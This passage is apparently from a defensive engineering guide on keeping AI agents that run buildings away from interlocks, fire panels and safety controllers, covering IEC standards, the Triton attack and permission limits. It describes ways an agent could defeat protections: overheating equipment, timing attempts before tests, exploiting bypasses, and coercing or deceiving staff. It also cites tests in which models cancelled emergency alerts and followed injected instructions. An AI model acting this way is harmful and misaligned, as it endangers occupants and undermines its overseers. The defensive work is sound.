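The designer should trace five things from the hazard to the device that stops it, because calling a device a "hardware interlock" doesn't prove that it is independent of the agent.

The interlock's sensor should measure the hazard directly, and the agent's control system should not use that sensor or be able to recalibrate it. If the interlock and the control system share a thermometer that reads 15 °C too low, the control system overheats the boiler and the interlock does not trip.

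The logic that triggers the interlock needs its own relay or processor. Marszal warns that a control system with a standby processor does not count as two independent systems.

The final actuator, such as the valve that cuts off the fuel, should be separate from the one the agent uses in normal operation. IEC allows a shared actuator only after an analysis, because a shared valve that sticks open can cause the emergency and prevent the response to it. IEC also normally requires a manual control, such as a push button, that works the final actuator without going through the logic.

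The equipment should enter its safe state when it loses power. If this isn't possible, IEC requires a backup supply and monitoring that detects a broken circuit or a loss of power. The designer should also check whether the agent can switch off that supply, for instance through a smart circuit breaker installed to save energy.

The **access path** matters most with an agent. It includes every network connection, account and programming port through which someone could change the interlock, and every person who might do so on the agent's instructions. For example, an electrician might raise a trip temperature because of a work order from the agent. Changes to an interlock therefore need approval from someone who does not take instructions from the agent. In 2003, IEC stated that where safety and ordinary functions share a system, access to program the ordinary functions must not be able to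 cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions.

### Wires or a program

An interlock's logic can be hardwired or programmable. A hardwired interlock is a circuit of switches, relays and contactors (heavy-duty relays for large currents). To change what it does, someone has to open a box and move a wire. It has few ways to fail, but some are dangerous, such as relay contacts welding together, and may stay hidden until the next test.

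A safety PLC is a programmable controller built for safety functions. It checks itself continuously and can find many of its own faults within seconds. It can also handle conditions that would otherwise need a wall full of relays. But someone can load a new program onto it, and attackers have done so. Each added condition also brings another chance of a design error.

When an agent runs a building, a hardwired circuit is clearly the better choice for a single condition such as "too hot". A robot cell with thirty doors, light beams and speed limits probably needs a safety PLC, and the owner should then make it physically impossible to load a program without a person at the cabinet. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to help draft a robot's safety rules but leaves decisions during operation to deterministic software.

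### The server room again

The first draft of the laboratory's server room fails nearly all of these tests. Its exit button, gas release and cooling all share their logic and access path with the agent, and its lock fails the power test.

The IEC requires a safety system's specification to list any states that are safe individually but create a separate hazard when they occur together. Its example is several relief valves opening at once into the same flare. Here, the list would include the combination of the lock and the gas.

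The redesign needs three functions, and two of them need no electronics.

| | Getting out | Keeping gas out while someone is inside | Stopping the heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | None; the person decides | None; the person closes a valve before entering | Separate thermostat near the ceiling |
| Logic | None | None | One relay |
| Final actuator | Handle that pulls back the latch | Hand valve in the gas pipe | Contactor in the servers' power supply |
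| Power | None needed | None needed | Contactor opens if its supply fails |
| Access path | Tools, at the door | The technician's own padlock | Dial inside a locked box |

Because the handle opens the door only from inside, the lock can stay shut against thieves during a power cut. If a technician forgets to reopen the gas valve, the room has no fire protection, so a lamp outside should show the valve's position. The fire alarm panel, with its own smoke detectors, should be the only thing that can release the gas automatically. The agent can receive a signal that the gas has been released, but it doesn't need a wire for sending signals back.

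To stop the heat, a thermostat has to cut power to the servers quickly. The air could warm by up to 10 °C a minute, so a room at 22 °C could reach the thermostat's 35 °C setting in about 80 seconds. If the thermostat lags the air by half a minute, the room could be at 40 °C before it acts. The contactor that cuts the power has to sit between the backup batteries and the servers. If it sat before the batteries, it would cut only the mains, and the servers would keep running on the batteries and heating the room.

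The finance director may worry that a faulty thermostat will switch off every server. Using three thermostats and a circuit that acts only when at least two agree would prevent this. By Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas, this arrangement's PFD, before counting common-cause failures, is (λT)², three times that of two channels that can each act alone. The owner therefore gets fewer false shutdowns but slightly less protection against heat. The loss is small because common-cause failures dominate the PFD in both arrangements.

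This approach works less well for the fume cupboards. They are safe only while their fans run, so no spring or open contact can bring them to a safe state. A separate airflow switch can sound an alarm and start a fan on its own circuit, but the alarm and fan both need power, and the IEC's rules on backup supplies and monitoring apply to them.

### What an agent does to the calculation

With the single-channel cut-out in place, the expected rate of overheating in the laboratory's boiler is

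0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.000009 a year,

or about once in 110,000 years. The agent may be able to change every factor except the last. It can stop the pump, keep the burner at full heat and silence the caretaker's alarm. If it does all this once a year, the calculation becomes

1 × 1 × 1 × 0.0088 = 0.0088 a year,

or once in 114 years. The result is a thousand times worse, although nobody has touched the cut-out.

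To get back to one accident in 100,000 years with the cut-out alone, the owner would need a risk reduction factor of 100,000, at the top of SIL 4. Restoring the lost layers is far more practical. Suppose the owner adds a bell with its own thermostat and a mechanical relief valve. The caretaker fails to respond to the bell one time in ten, and the valve fails one time in a hundred. If these layers share no causes of failure with the cut-out, the rate falls to about 0.000009 again. The caretaker must also be free to answer the bell, whatever messages the agent sends.

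An agent could try more often than once a year, but daily attempts would not multiply the risk by 365. The cut-out is either working or broken, and if it works on Monday, it will almost certainly work on Tuesday. Multiplying the PFD by 365 treats each attempt as independent, so the result, 3.2 accidents a year, is too high and makes the cut-out look almost worthless.

An attempt succeeds only if the cut-out has already developed a hidden fault. Such faults occur at a rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about 0.0175 a year. If each fault allows at most one accident before people notice and repair it, accidents average at most 0.0175 a year, or one in 57 years, however often the agent tries. Lundteigen and Rausand give the same limit for functions that have to act often, and Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* states that the rate of accidents cannot exceed the rate of dangerous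 undetected failures.

The Analog Devices article also gives an approximation, the Henley–Kumamoto equation, for the range between rare and constant demands. With δ attempts a year, and λ and T expressed in years, the accident rate is

λ × (1 − e^(−δT/2)).

| Attempts per year | PFD × attempts | Henley–Kumamoto equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0069 |
| 12 | 0.11 | 0.0175 |
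| 365 | 3.2 | 0.0175 |

The two methods agree when demands are rare. At one attempt a month, the equation's result is practically at the limit. Hokstad (2014) derives a related result in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* by assuming that each demand also tests the safety function, and argues that engineers should use one general expression for both rare and frequent demands.

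The chance of a hidden fault is highest just before the yearly test, when it reaches λT, or 0.0175. An agent that read the maintenance calendar could reach the limit with one attempt a year, on the day before the test, instead of one every month. Keeping the test date secret would therefore gain the owner a factor of two at most.

This limit is the most useful part of the older method for an installation with an agent. The pump's failure rate and the caretaker's record hold only if nobody is trying to cause an accident. The cut-out's failure rate depends on springs, contacts and dust, so it stays the same whatever led the agent to overheat the boiler. Even a more capable model cannot get past a working spring that it has no way to reach.

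### When the limit fails

The limit no longer applies if the agent can raise the interlock's trip temperature or suspend its function, because the agent can then get past the interlock without waiting 57 years for a fault.

It also assumes that people stop the boiler after the first failure. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a two-channel system under increasingly frequent demands. The accident rate kept rising with the number of demands if the equipment stayed in use while both channels were under repair, but levelled off if people took it out of service. A blocked attempt can help the owner by revealing that one channel has failed, but only if someone checks which channels acted and records the result.

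Frequent attempts can also change the failure rate λ. exida, a safety consultancy, notes that certain sticking faults do not occur in a solenoid valve that moves more than once a week. But frequent use also wears parts out. If an agent triggered a relay every minute, the relay would reach its design life of 100,000 operations in 70 days. IEC's rule that equipment should normally stay in its safe state until someone resets it largely prevents such repeated triggering. If the caretaker has to press a button beside the boiler after each shutdown, the agent gets one attempt per press, and the caretaker has a reason to ask what is going on.

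Design errors are the most serious exception. A thermostat beside an air inlet may stay cool while the far corner of the server room overheats. An ordinary fault might never expose that mistake, but an agent that tries different combinations of fans and dampers could find it and then use it every time. Neither λ nor the PFD includes design errors. Simple interlocks are valuable partly because a reviewer can check everything they do. A circuit with one thermostat and one contactor has very few states, but nobody could have checked every state of the Therac-25's software.

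The limit applies to each interlock separately, so the expected number of hidden faults grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose the company with the same agent in 500 buildings has a boiler with a single-channel cut-out in each. On an average night, about four of the cut-outs (500 × 0.0088) have a hidden fault. One planted message that reached all the agents could overheat those four boilers before morning. With two channels and a β of 5%, the expected number falls to about 0.3. The owner of a single building might reasonably leave out the second channel, but the company would find that hard to justify.

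Safety integrity level (SIL) labels can also mislead owners. A manufacturer can sell this cut-out as SIL 2 because its probability of failure on demand is 0.0088, but that rating applies to functions that rarely have to act. A persistent agent could make the cut-out act often, and under the limits for frequent use, its failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour meets only SIL 1.

These measures don't help people who need the boiler to run. Lundteigen and Rausand note that unnecessary shutdowns can create hazards. When a railway signalling system shuts down, for example, staff direct trains by hand and might send two onto the same section of track. An agent could deliberately trigger the boiler's cut-out to withhold heat, and a locked boiler room could keep people from reaching the reset button. Whoever will run the burner without the agent therefore needs to be able to get into the room at night.

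## Keeping the agent away from the safety system

The boiler's cut-out is easy to keep out of the agent's reach because it is a switch and a spring, and changing them takes a screwdriver. The laboratory's fire alarm panel is harder to protect because it is a small computer, which controls when gas floods the server room. It has a network port, an installer reprograms it from a laptop, and its maker offers to service it over the internet. Contractors also ask the caretaker to turn off its smoke detectors whenever they drill. Each of these gives an agent a possible way to interfere with the panel, and intruders used several similar routes against a refinery in 2017.

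### The Triton attack

On the evening of 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant, according to E&E News. The shutdown came from Triconex safety controllers, computers made by Schneider Electric that stop a process when it becomes dangerous. Investigators found malware, later named Triton, on at least six of the controllers. The malware let intruders reprogram them remotely. If the intruders had disabled the shutdowns and then disturbed the process, the plant could have released toxic gas or exploded.

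The intruders got into the company's office computers through a badly configured firewall. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that they were there for at least a year before they reached the safety controllers. They moved from the office network to the plant's network, and then to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

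The attack came to light partly by luck. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant went into its safe state. The self-check that exposed the intruders also catches faulty electronics, and better-written malware might have passed it. After an earlier shutdown in June, Schneider Electric's specialists tested the controller, took it to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They treated the shutdown as a malfunction, the plant restarted, and the intruders kept their access for another two months.

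Each controller had a key switch on its front panel. The controller accepts changes when the key is set to PROGRAM, and should run its existing program and refuse a new one when the key is set to RUN. E&E News reports that the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in PROGRAM. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, also says the malware could install itself only in that position. Turning the key back would not have removed the malware, and a government analysis quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2018) found that, once installed, it could change the controller's memory in any key position, including RUN.

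If software interprets the key's position, the key is therefore a good barrier against a first change but a poor one against later changes. On the laboratory's fire alarm panel, the key should physically disconnect the programming port, so that no program can override it. The FBI and ICS-CERT also recommend an alarm on operators' screens whenever a safety controller is in PROGRAM mode. If an agent manages those screens, the owner should add a lamp wired directly to the key switch.

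In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric blamed the customer for a series of missteps, including the network connection and the key. These were serious mistakes, but the malware also exploited a flaw in Schneider Electric's controller. In *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, Jamal and Daniels point instead to a lack of clear standards on dividing networks. Jamal worked at Petro Rabigh and Daniels at Saudi Aramco, which part-owns Petro Rabigh, so they had their own reasons to look for causes other than the customer's mistakes.

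### Why safety engineers needed security

Functional safety usually deals with broken parts and design mistakes, not deliberate attempts to get past a barrier. If someone loads a harmful program into a safety controller, the controller's probability of failure on demand becomes 1, however reliable its electronics are and however often its relays are tested.

Before the August shutdown, HSE (2017), Britain's workplace safety regulator, was telling companies that the second edition of IEC 61511 had specific requirements on cyber threats. In a presentation, HSE (2019) listed the changes that had made attacks a credible threat to safety. Control and safety systems increasingly used off-the-shelf technology, and companies had connected more of them to make operation and maintenance easier. An attack could therefore affect both systems, but a layer-of-protection analysis multiplies their failure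 rates as if they failed independently. StJohn-Green (2019), in *If It Is Not Secure, It Is Not Safe*, argues that networked digital technology makes the existing safety analysis inadequate for these risks.

Triton required a skilled team, long access to the victim's network and software written for one model of controller. Such work is becoming easier to automate. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents network access to real controllers running simulated processes, and the agents sustained their assigned physical effect in 75 of 240 runs. A designer should assume that an agent can operate any controller it can reach over a network, even if nobody has given it instructions or a password.

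The surest protection has no software to alter. This approach, called cyber-informed engineering, uses the physical design to limit what an attack could do and relies on computer security for the rest. Jeffries and colleagues recommend pressure relief valves, dikes that contain spills, and safety logic built from relays. They add that an owner with such barriers can accept the risk of running the plant while technicians restore a compromised safety controller. That matters in a care home, where shutting down the boiler as a precaution would itself cut off the heat.

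The laboratory's owner could apply the same idea to the gas by replacing it with ordinary sprinklers. These have glass bulbs that burst at about 68 °C, so no command can set them off, and water does not remove the oxygen from a room. Sprinklers would ruin the servers and respond later than smoke detectors. But if the company keeps copies of its data elsewhere, losing the servers may be acceptable in order to remove one of the two most dangerous entries on its list.

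### Dividing the network

Some safety functions, such as the fire alarm panel's, do need software. For these, the IEC 62443 series of security standards divides an installation into zones. Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* defines a zone as a physical or functional group of assets with common security requirements. A conduit is a controlled connection between zones. The owner lists what may pass through each conduit and blocks everything else.

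Safety equipment belongs in its own zone. If the owner cannot separate it from ordinary equipment, IEC 62443 treats the whole shared zone as safety-related and requires stricter protection for it. An agent in that zone would be working inside the safety system. The standard also puts temporarily connected devices such as laptops in separate zones, along with devices that connect from outside.

For the laboratory, the division might look like this:

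| Zone | What it contains | What may enter | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fire alarm panel, boiler cut-out, server-room thermostat, airflow alarms | Nothing over a network | On/off signals |
| Safety engineering | Laptop and program files for the fire alarm panel | Updates on a scanned drive | Programs, by cable, with the panel's key turned |
| Building control | Building management system, valve and fan controllers, door locks | The agent's permitted commands | Temperatures, valve positions, faults |
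| Agent | The agent and its tools | Readings, messages from staff | Commands, messages to staff |
| Office | Email, staff directory, contracts | Ordinary internet traffic | Work orders |

A firewall between two zones filters traffic using a list of rules, which someone can get wrong, as happened at Petro Rabigh. A data diode is stronger because its hardware allows traffic in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at the sending end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the receiving end. The receiver cannot signal that a message was lost, so the sender has to repeat important ones.

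An even simpler arrangement is often enough in a building. The agent can learn of a gas release from a relay contact in a separate circuit, and nothing it does to that circuit can change the panel.

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend the same direction of data flow for AI in general. Equipment inside the plant should push data out to the AI system, which should have no persistent access to the plant. If data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and a staging area whose contents people can audit. They also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

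The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models can be unreliable. A model can invent a plausible reading or answer, and an operator may act on it. The warning therefore applies even to a well-meaning agent, which should not decide when to release the gas or whether a detector is faulty enough to ignore.

An agent that runs a building's heating needs to send commands to the valves, so the owner cannot apply the one-way rule to the whole building. But the agent doesn't need to send commands to the fire alarm panel, the boiler cut-out or the server-room thermostat, so the owner can make every connection from the safety zone one-way and leave a narrow two-way conduit between the agent and the building controls. The agencies' example of AI monitoring is a maintenance system that only reads data, which is a much easier case.

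### Laptops, remote support and passwords

An engineering workstation holds the software that writes new programs to a controller. Whoever controls the workstation can change the interlock, even if the agent's own network has no connection to the safety zone. The FBI therefore advises owners to connect these workstations only to the safety network. For a fire alarm panel, the workstation could be a laptop that stays in a locked cupboard and never goes online.

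AI products make this rule harder to follow. An assistant like Siemens's engineering agent is useful on a design computer in an office. But if a company installed it on the workstation that programs the safety controllers, there would be another AI agent behind the barrier meant to keep out the one that controls the equipment.

Remote support is another route to the safety system. HSE lists maintenance and software upgrades among the sources of cyber threats to plants, and a technician who logs in from another city needs much the same access as an attacker. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which four other US government departments and agencies co-wrote, strongly recommends a jump host, a well-protected computer that all remote users must go through. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a physical key, and can record the session.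 Plants often open the connection to a supplier only during a fixed maintenance window.

Zero trust means checking the identity and context of each request instead of trusting everyone inside the network, on the assumption that an intruder is already there. CISA warns that applying the office version unchanged to industrial equipment is neither reasonable nor feasible. For example, a login that depends on an outside server might lock a technician out during an emergency. CISA therefore calls for emergency accounts that work for a limited time and leave a detailed record of their use.

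The approach helps only partly with an agent, because a hijacked agent has a genuine account and uses the tools its owner gave it. Intruders who use a system's own tools are said to be "living off the land", and CISA notes that such activity is hard to detect. Checking the agent's identity confirms which software sent a command, but not whether a planted message prompted it.

An agent that finds stored credentials could get around all these protections. CISA tells owners not to connect the systems that manage office logins directly to those for industrial equipment, because one stolen password could then open both. An agent that reads staff email may simply come across a password, for instance in an installer's handover notes. The owner can keep passwords in a vault, a program that stores them and can change them regularly, and give the agent no access to it. The agent also needs its own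 account. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that logs identify the AI separately from people and other machines, so that an investigator can tell which actions were the agent's.

Drawings and emergency plans deserve similar care. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety information as highly valuable to attackers. After the August shutdown, the intruders at Petro Rabigh broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded. An agent with access to the company's shared folders could, without a break-in, read the company's plan for dealing with the agent itself.

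### Bypasses and silenced alarms

Technicians sometimes must suspend a protection, for instance to test a smoke detector without releasing fire-suppression gas. CISA and ASD's ACSC list bypasses of safety processes among the risks of using AI in operational technology. Some plants allow bypasses over a network. Jamal and Daniels describe a common design in which the control system can send requests to the safety system to reset or bypass an interlock. An agent that can write to the control system might be able to send those requests too.

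Even an honest bypass costs more protection than it seems to. Suppose technicians bypass the boiler's cut-out for eight hours a month to keep the building warm while they work on it. That makes 96 hours a year, or 1.1% of the time. If the boiler overheats at a random moment, the chance that the cut-out fails to act is

0.0088 + 0.011 ≈ 0.02,

so the cut-out meets only SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. An agent that knows about the bypass can do much worse. It can overheat the boiler during those eight hours, when the chance of failure is 1.

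The owner should therefore disconnect the agent from a piece of equipment before anyone bypasses its protection. A trapped key can enforce this order without software. The key normally sits in a switch that connects the agent's commands to the burner, and a technician must turn the switch off to remove the key. The same key unlocks the bypass and stays trapped there until the technician restores the cut-out. There is only one key, so the agent cannot run the burner while the cut-out is off.

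Two people should approve each bypass, one who needs it and another who has checked the reason at the equipment. A timer inside the safety system should then end the bypass, because people forget to. For the fire alarm panel, a four-hour bypass might cover a morning's drilling.

An automatic end can also be dangerous, because if the smoke detectors come back on while the air is full of dust, the panel may release the gas with the contractors still in the server room. The padlocked hand valve prevents this release if they closed it before starting. A buzzer 15 minutes before the end would give them time to stop or to ask for an extension at the panel.

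The agent should also lose the right to cancel alarms. In Anthropic's emergency-alert test, several models used a power intended for drills to cancel a call for help. On the laboratory's list, stopping the fume extraction has a leverage score of 5 if the agent can also silence the alarm and 3 if it cannot. Removing this right is probably the easiest improvement the laboratory can make.

Where most alarms are false, as at Nvidia's headquarters, an agent can help sort them without having the right to cancel any. It can put the likely real alarms at the top of a list and explain its reasons, while every alarm stays visible until a person closes it. An agent could still hide a real alarm among hundreds of false ones, so the airflow alarm and the boiler's bell should have distinct sounds, on circuits that the agent cannot ring or silence.

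### Persuading someone to make the change

An agent with no connection to the fire alarm panel can still write to the caretaker. It might say that a smoke detector is faulty, attach a work order and ask for a bypass before the weekend. ICS-CERT's advice on social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access, concentrates on unsolicited attachments and suspicious links. That advice helps against strangers, but the caretaker may have received a hundred sensible requests from the agent and have no reason to doubt this one.

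Two-person approval works only if the two people have separate information. Suppose each would wrongly approve one false request in ten. If they judge independently, both will approve the same false request one time in a hundred. If both rely on the agent's work order, the second will usually repeat the first one's mistake, a common-cause failure that keeps the rate close to one in ten. The second person should look at the detector or phone the contractor.

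When Petro Rabigh added login codes sent by text message, the intruders captured the codes by changing the phone numbers in the company's contact lists. An agent that maintains the staff directory could redirect a check in the same way, so the phone numbers for confirming a bypass should be on a printed card inside the panel's door.

Requiring two approvers also makes coercion harder. An agent that threatens to expose one person's secret still needs the other to agree, and either of them can report the request. This protection is lost if one person can borrow the other's key or password.

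At night the laboratory may have only one person in it, and nobody should have to wait for a colleague in an emergency. One person should always be able to open a door, stop the boiler or start the spare extraction fan. These actions don't need a second approval because they don't remove any protection. A bypass, which does need one, can wait until morning, with the equipment off if necessary.

### What separation costs

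Owners have good reasons to connect their equipment. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and several partners, mentions real-time analytics, predictive maintenance and remote administration. Safety can also be a reason. Allen (2022), in *Cyber Security*, observes that companies collect data from their controllers to reduce the effects of unwanted shutdowns, and that the connections this requires expose safety controllers to new threats.

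Jamal and Daniels compare four ways to arrange control and safety systems. The last column applies their comparison to an agent that can write to the control system.

| Design | Benefit | Drawback | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated: no connection | Control-system changes are less of a concern for safety | Separate screens; USB drives for records and updates | Persuade a person |
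| Interfaced: limited direct link | Operators see some safety data on their usual screens | More engineering work, incomplete diagnostics | Send resets or bypass requests, unless the designer removes them |
| Integrated, with restrictions | Full information, probably much lower cost | Firewalls may fail or be compromised | Look for one weakness in the restrictions |
| Integrated, open | Simplest to manage | Serious exposure; does not comply with IEC 61511 | Reach the safety controllers directly |

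Two product managers at Emerson, which sells control systems, defend integration in Control Engineering (2019). They argue that a good integrated system has a single entry point to its safety functions, which is easier to guard than five. They also note that an isolated system still needs updates, which often arrive on USB drives that are hard to protect. Stuxnet, the malware that reportedly damaged Iranian centrifuges, entered isolated networks on such drives. Jamal and Daniels add that people tend to neglect the security of equipment they believe to be isolated.

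The argument for a single entrance is strongest when the intruder starts outside, but an agent that runs the building is already inside the control system. In an integrated product, some of the same security layers protect both control and safety, so a flaw in one of them could expose both. Integration also makes it tempting to give the agent a single account for the whole building.

Isolation is the better choice for the laboratory, because most of its interlocks have no software to update and the caretaker can walk to the fire alarm panel to read it. Isolation would be much harder at a chemical plant with hundreds of safety functions, where operators need to see what the safety system is doing when something goes wrong. A data diode would give them the readings on their usual screens, though resets and bypasses would still require someone at the cabinet.

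The pressure to connect safety systems for remote support is strongest in a large fleet. Suppose each building's fire alarm panel needs 12 technician visits a year at $400 each. The owner of one building pays $4,800 and may hardly notice, but a company with 500 buildings pays $2.4 million and will want the panels online. If nine of the 12 visits only involve reading a fault code, a one-way link can send the code out instead. The company then pays $600,000 a year for the remaining visits, plus the cost of the links, and anyone changing a panel still has to do it in person.

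## Limiting what the agent can command

The agent can't reach the safety system, but it still has a two-way connection to the building controls and can do a lot of harm through it without triggering an interlock. The server-room thermostat cuts the power at 35 °C, but so far nothing prevents the agent from holding the room at 34 °C, leaving the offices at 12 °C or starting and stopping fans all night. Because interlocks act only when conditions are close to dangerous, the owner also has to limit what the agent can do the rest of the time. The owner decides how much authority the agent has over each device and enforces those limits with a command checker, software outside the agent that allows, alters or refuses each command before it reaches a controller.

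### Four grants of authority

An agent has the least authority when it can only recommend changes and a person decides whether to make them. This works better for rare decisions than for constant ones, because an agent that makes a recommendation every five minutes produces 288 a day, too many for anyone to examine. An agent can also diagnose a problem correctly and still give bad advice. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises that a chemical reactor has lost its cooling, then recommends a step that relies on a suspect flow measurement.

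The next grant lets the agent choose setpoints. A setpoint is a target, such as 21 °C, that a controller maintains automatically. An engineer fixes the permitted range in the controller, which might be 19 to 23 °C for the care home's bedrooms. The upper limit protects residents from overheating. The lower limit removes most of the agent's leverage, because the agent can't use a setpoint to leave the bedrooms unheated. It could threaten to cool them from 23 °C to 19 °C, but few managers would approve a forbidden remote account to avoid that. The lower limit should match the written baseline of what occupants are entitled to. It protects them only if the agent has no other way to stop the heat, such as switching off the boiler's pump.

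When a task requires the agent to start and stop equipment, the controller can limit how often and for how long. For example, it might let the agent stop an office ventilation unit when electricity is expensive, but only for up to 15 minutes in any two hours, and then restart the unit without waiting for a command. Such limits also reduce wear. A relay that would wear out in 70 days if the agent triggered it every minute would last almost two years if triggered every ten minutes.

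Direct control is the strongest permission and lets the agent set any valve position or motor speed at any time. Few building tasks need it, and a language model may be too slow for it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of industrial equipment, which matter more when the AI takes an active part in control.

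Whether a person must approve each command is a separate choice. The care home could let the agent choose any setpoint from 19 to 23 °C without approval, but require a nurse's approval for 17 °C in an empty bedroom. Misra and colleagues distinguish an advisory level, a supervised level where a person approves bounded actions, and a constrained autonomous level where the model works within a fixed list of actions and limits.

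### From advice to control in data centres

Between 2016 and 2018, Google moved the cooling of its data centres from AI recommendations to automatic AI control. Gamble and Gao (2018) recount in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind first built a system that recommended cooling settings. Operators learned from it, but told the developers that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The next version sent its settings straight to the cooling equipment.

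Every five minutes, this system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It discarded combinations it had low confidence in and checked the best of the rest against the operators' list of safety limits. The data centre's local control system then checked the settings against its own limits before applying them. The developers kept the system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

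DeepMind and Google later tried a similar system in two buildings run with the equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions that earn a high score, here for low energy use. To account for weather and occupancy, the researchers alternated daily between the new system and Trane's usual rules. Every five minutes, the software sampled 100,000 permitted combinations of up to 12 settings and predicted the results of each. It removed those likely to break a limit and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The building management system could still change the settings before passing them to the equipment.

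The software enforced limits on both the commands and their results. Software can guarantee limits on commands, such as a minimum water temperature setpoint, by checking that each value is within a set range. Limits on results, such as the water temperature half an hour later, depend on predictions. Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee these limits, so they designed the system to respect them if its predictions were correct, and adjusted it by hand when necessary.

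Other companies have continued this work. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) mentions a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe that software agents took over in 2020, and a system that cools network sites for the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS. In a newer trial, NTT Data and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin use predicted server temperatures to adjust cooling, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. The public evidence is still thin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from the Trane buildings as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

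Unlike a language-model agent, these cooling systems also cannot write to anyone. They only choose numbers for a fixed set of devices. An agent with the same 12 settings and an email account could use the settings to threaten people, so the older systems' good record is weak evidence that such an agent would not coerce its operators.

### Permissions for each device

Least privilege means giving an account only the rights its task requires. Building platforms may not offer rights that narrow. On SmartThings, for example, apps that only needed to lock a door could also unlock it. The owner can instead give the platform's account to the command checker, so that the agent never holds a password for the building management system. The agent sends its requests to the checker, which accepts only a short list of commands.

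For the laboratory, the list might look like this:

| Equipment | What the agent may do | What happens without a command |
|---|---|---|
| Server-room cooling | Choose the cooling power, from 50 to 70 kW | Controller holds the room at 22 °C |
| Office heating | Choose a setpoint from 19 to 23 °C | Controller holds 21 °C |
| Fume-cupboard fans | Raise the airflow above a safe minimum; supply fans follow automatically | Fans run at the safe minimum |
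| Office ventilation | Stop it for up to 15 minutes in any two hours | Ventilation follows its timetable |
| Door locks | Nothing | Card readers and inside handles work as usual |
| Fire alarm panel | Receive a signal that gas has been released | Panel works as usual |
| Cameras, door log, staff email | Nothing | Not applicable |

The third column matters as much as the second because it determines what the agent can withhold by doing nothing. Eight Sleep's beds kept their last setting when the connection failed, but here each command expires, and the controller then returns to a setting that an engineer chose in advance.

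The agent's access to information should be limited in the same way. An occupancy sensor can signal the fan controller directly, so the agent doesn't need to know which rooms are in use. To plan tomorrow's heating, the agent needs only the expected number of people on each floor. It should not receive live counts at night, since a count of one shows that somebody is alone. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise owners to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially those hosted by an outside company. One drawback is that the agent can no longer remind a particular chemist to close a fume cupboard.

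### Who may change the agent's duties

An agent reads requests from its manager, maintenance tickets, weather forecasts and perhaps messages from other agents. The owner has to decide which of these can change what the agent is supposed to do. In the lunar habitat tests, Grok 4.7 followed an attacker's instructions when they arrived on a trusted channel but ignored the same words on a peer channel. Habdank therefore advises deployers to set these permissions outside the model, and to protect any channel that can amend a standing duty as carefully as an administrator's account. Text the agent retrieves should never be able to amend a duty if breaking that duty would do irreversible harm.

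In the laboratory, the facilities manager could change setpoints through a screen that requires a login, but only within the ranges in the table. The agent would treat tickets, emails and forecasts only as information. An engineer could change the ranges only at the checker itself, and a second person would review the change. The agent's instructions should explain these rules, but the ranges hold even if a planted message causes the agent to ignore them. The ranges also hold if someone steals the manager's password, but the thief could still change setpoints within them, so the owner should never give any channel more authority than a thief could safely have.

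An agent may sometimes argue for more authority, for example by reporting that a pipe is about to burst and requesting direct control of a valve. Misra and colleagues allow authority to shrink during operation, such as when a sensor becomes unreliable, but never to grow because the model claims it needs to. A true report of a bursting pipe should go to a person who can close the valve. This rule may one day lead to a flooded floor, but without it, a false report of an emergency would be the easiest way around every other limit.

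The checker can also reduce the agent's authority in several ways at once. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong et al., 2026) defines an "autonomy envelope" with three parts: how independently the agent may act, which actions and tools it may use, and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. For instance, if the server room's temperature sensors give conflicting readings, the checker could let the agent only advise on cooling while leaving its authority over the office heating unchanged.

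### Why the text of a command is not enough

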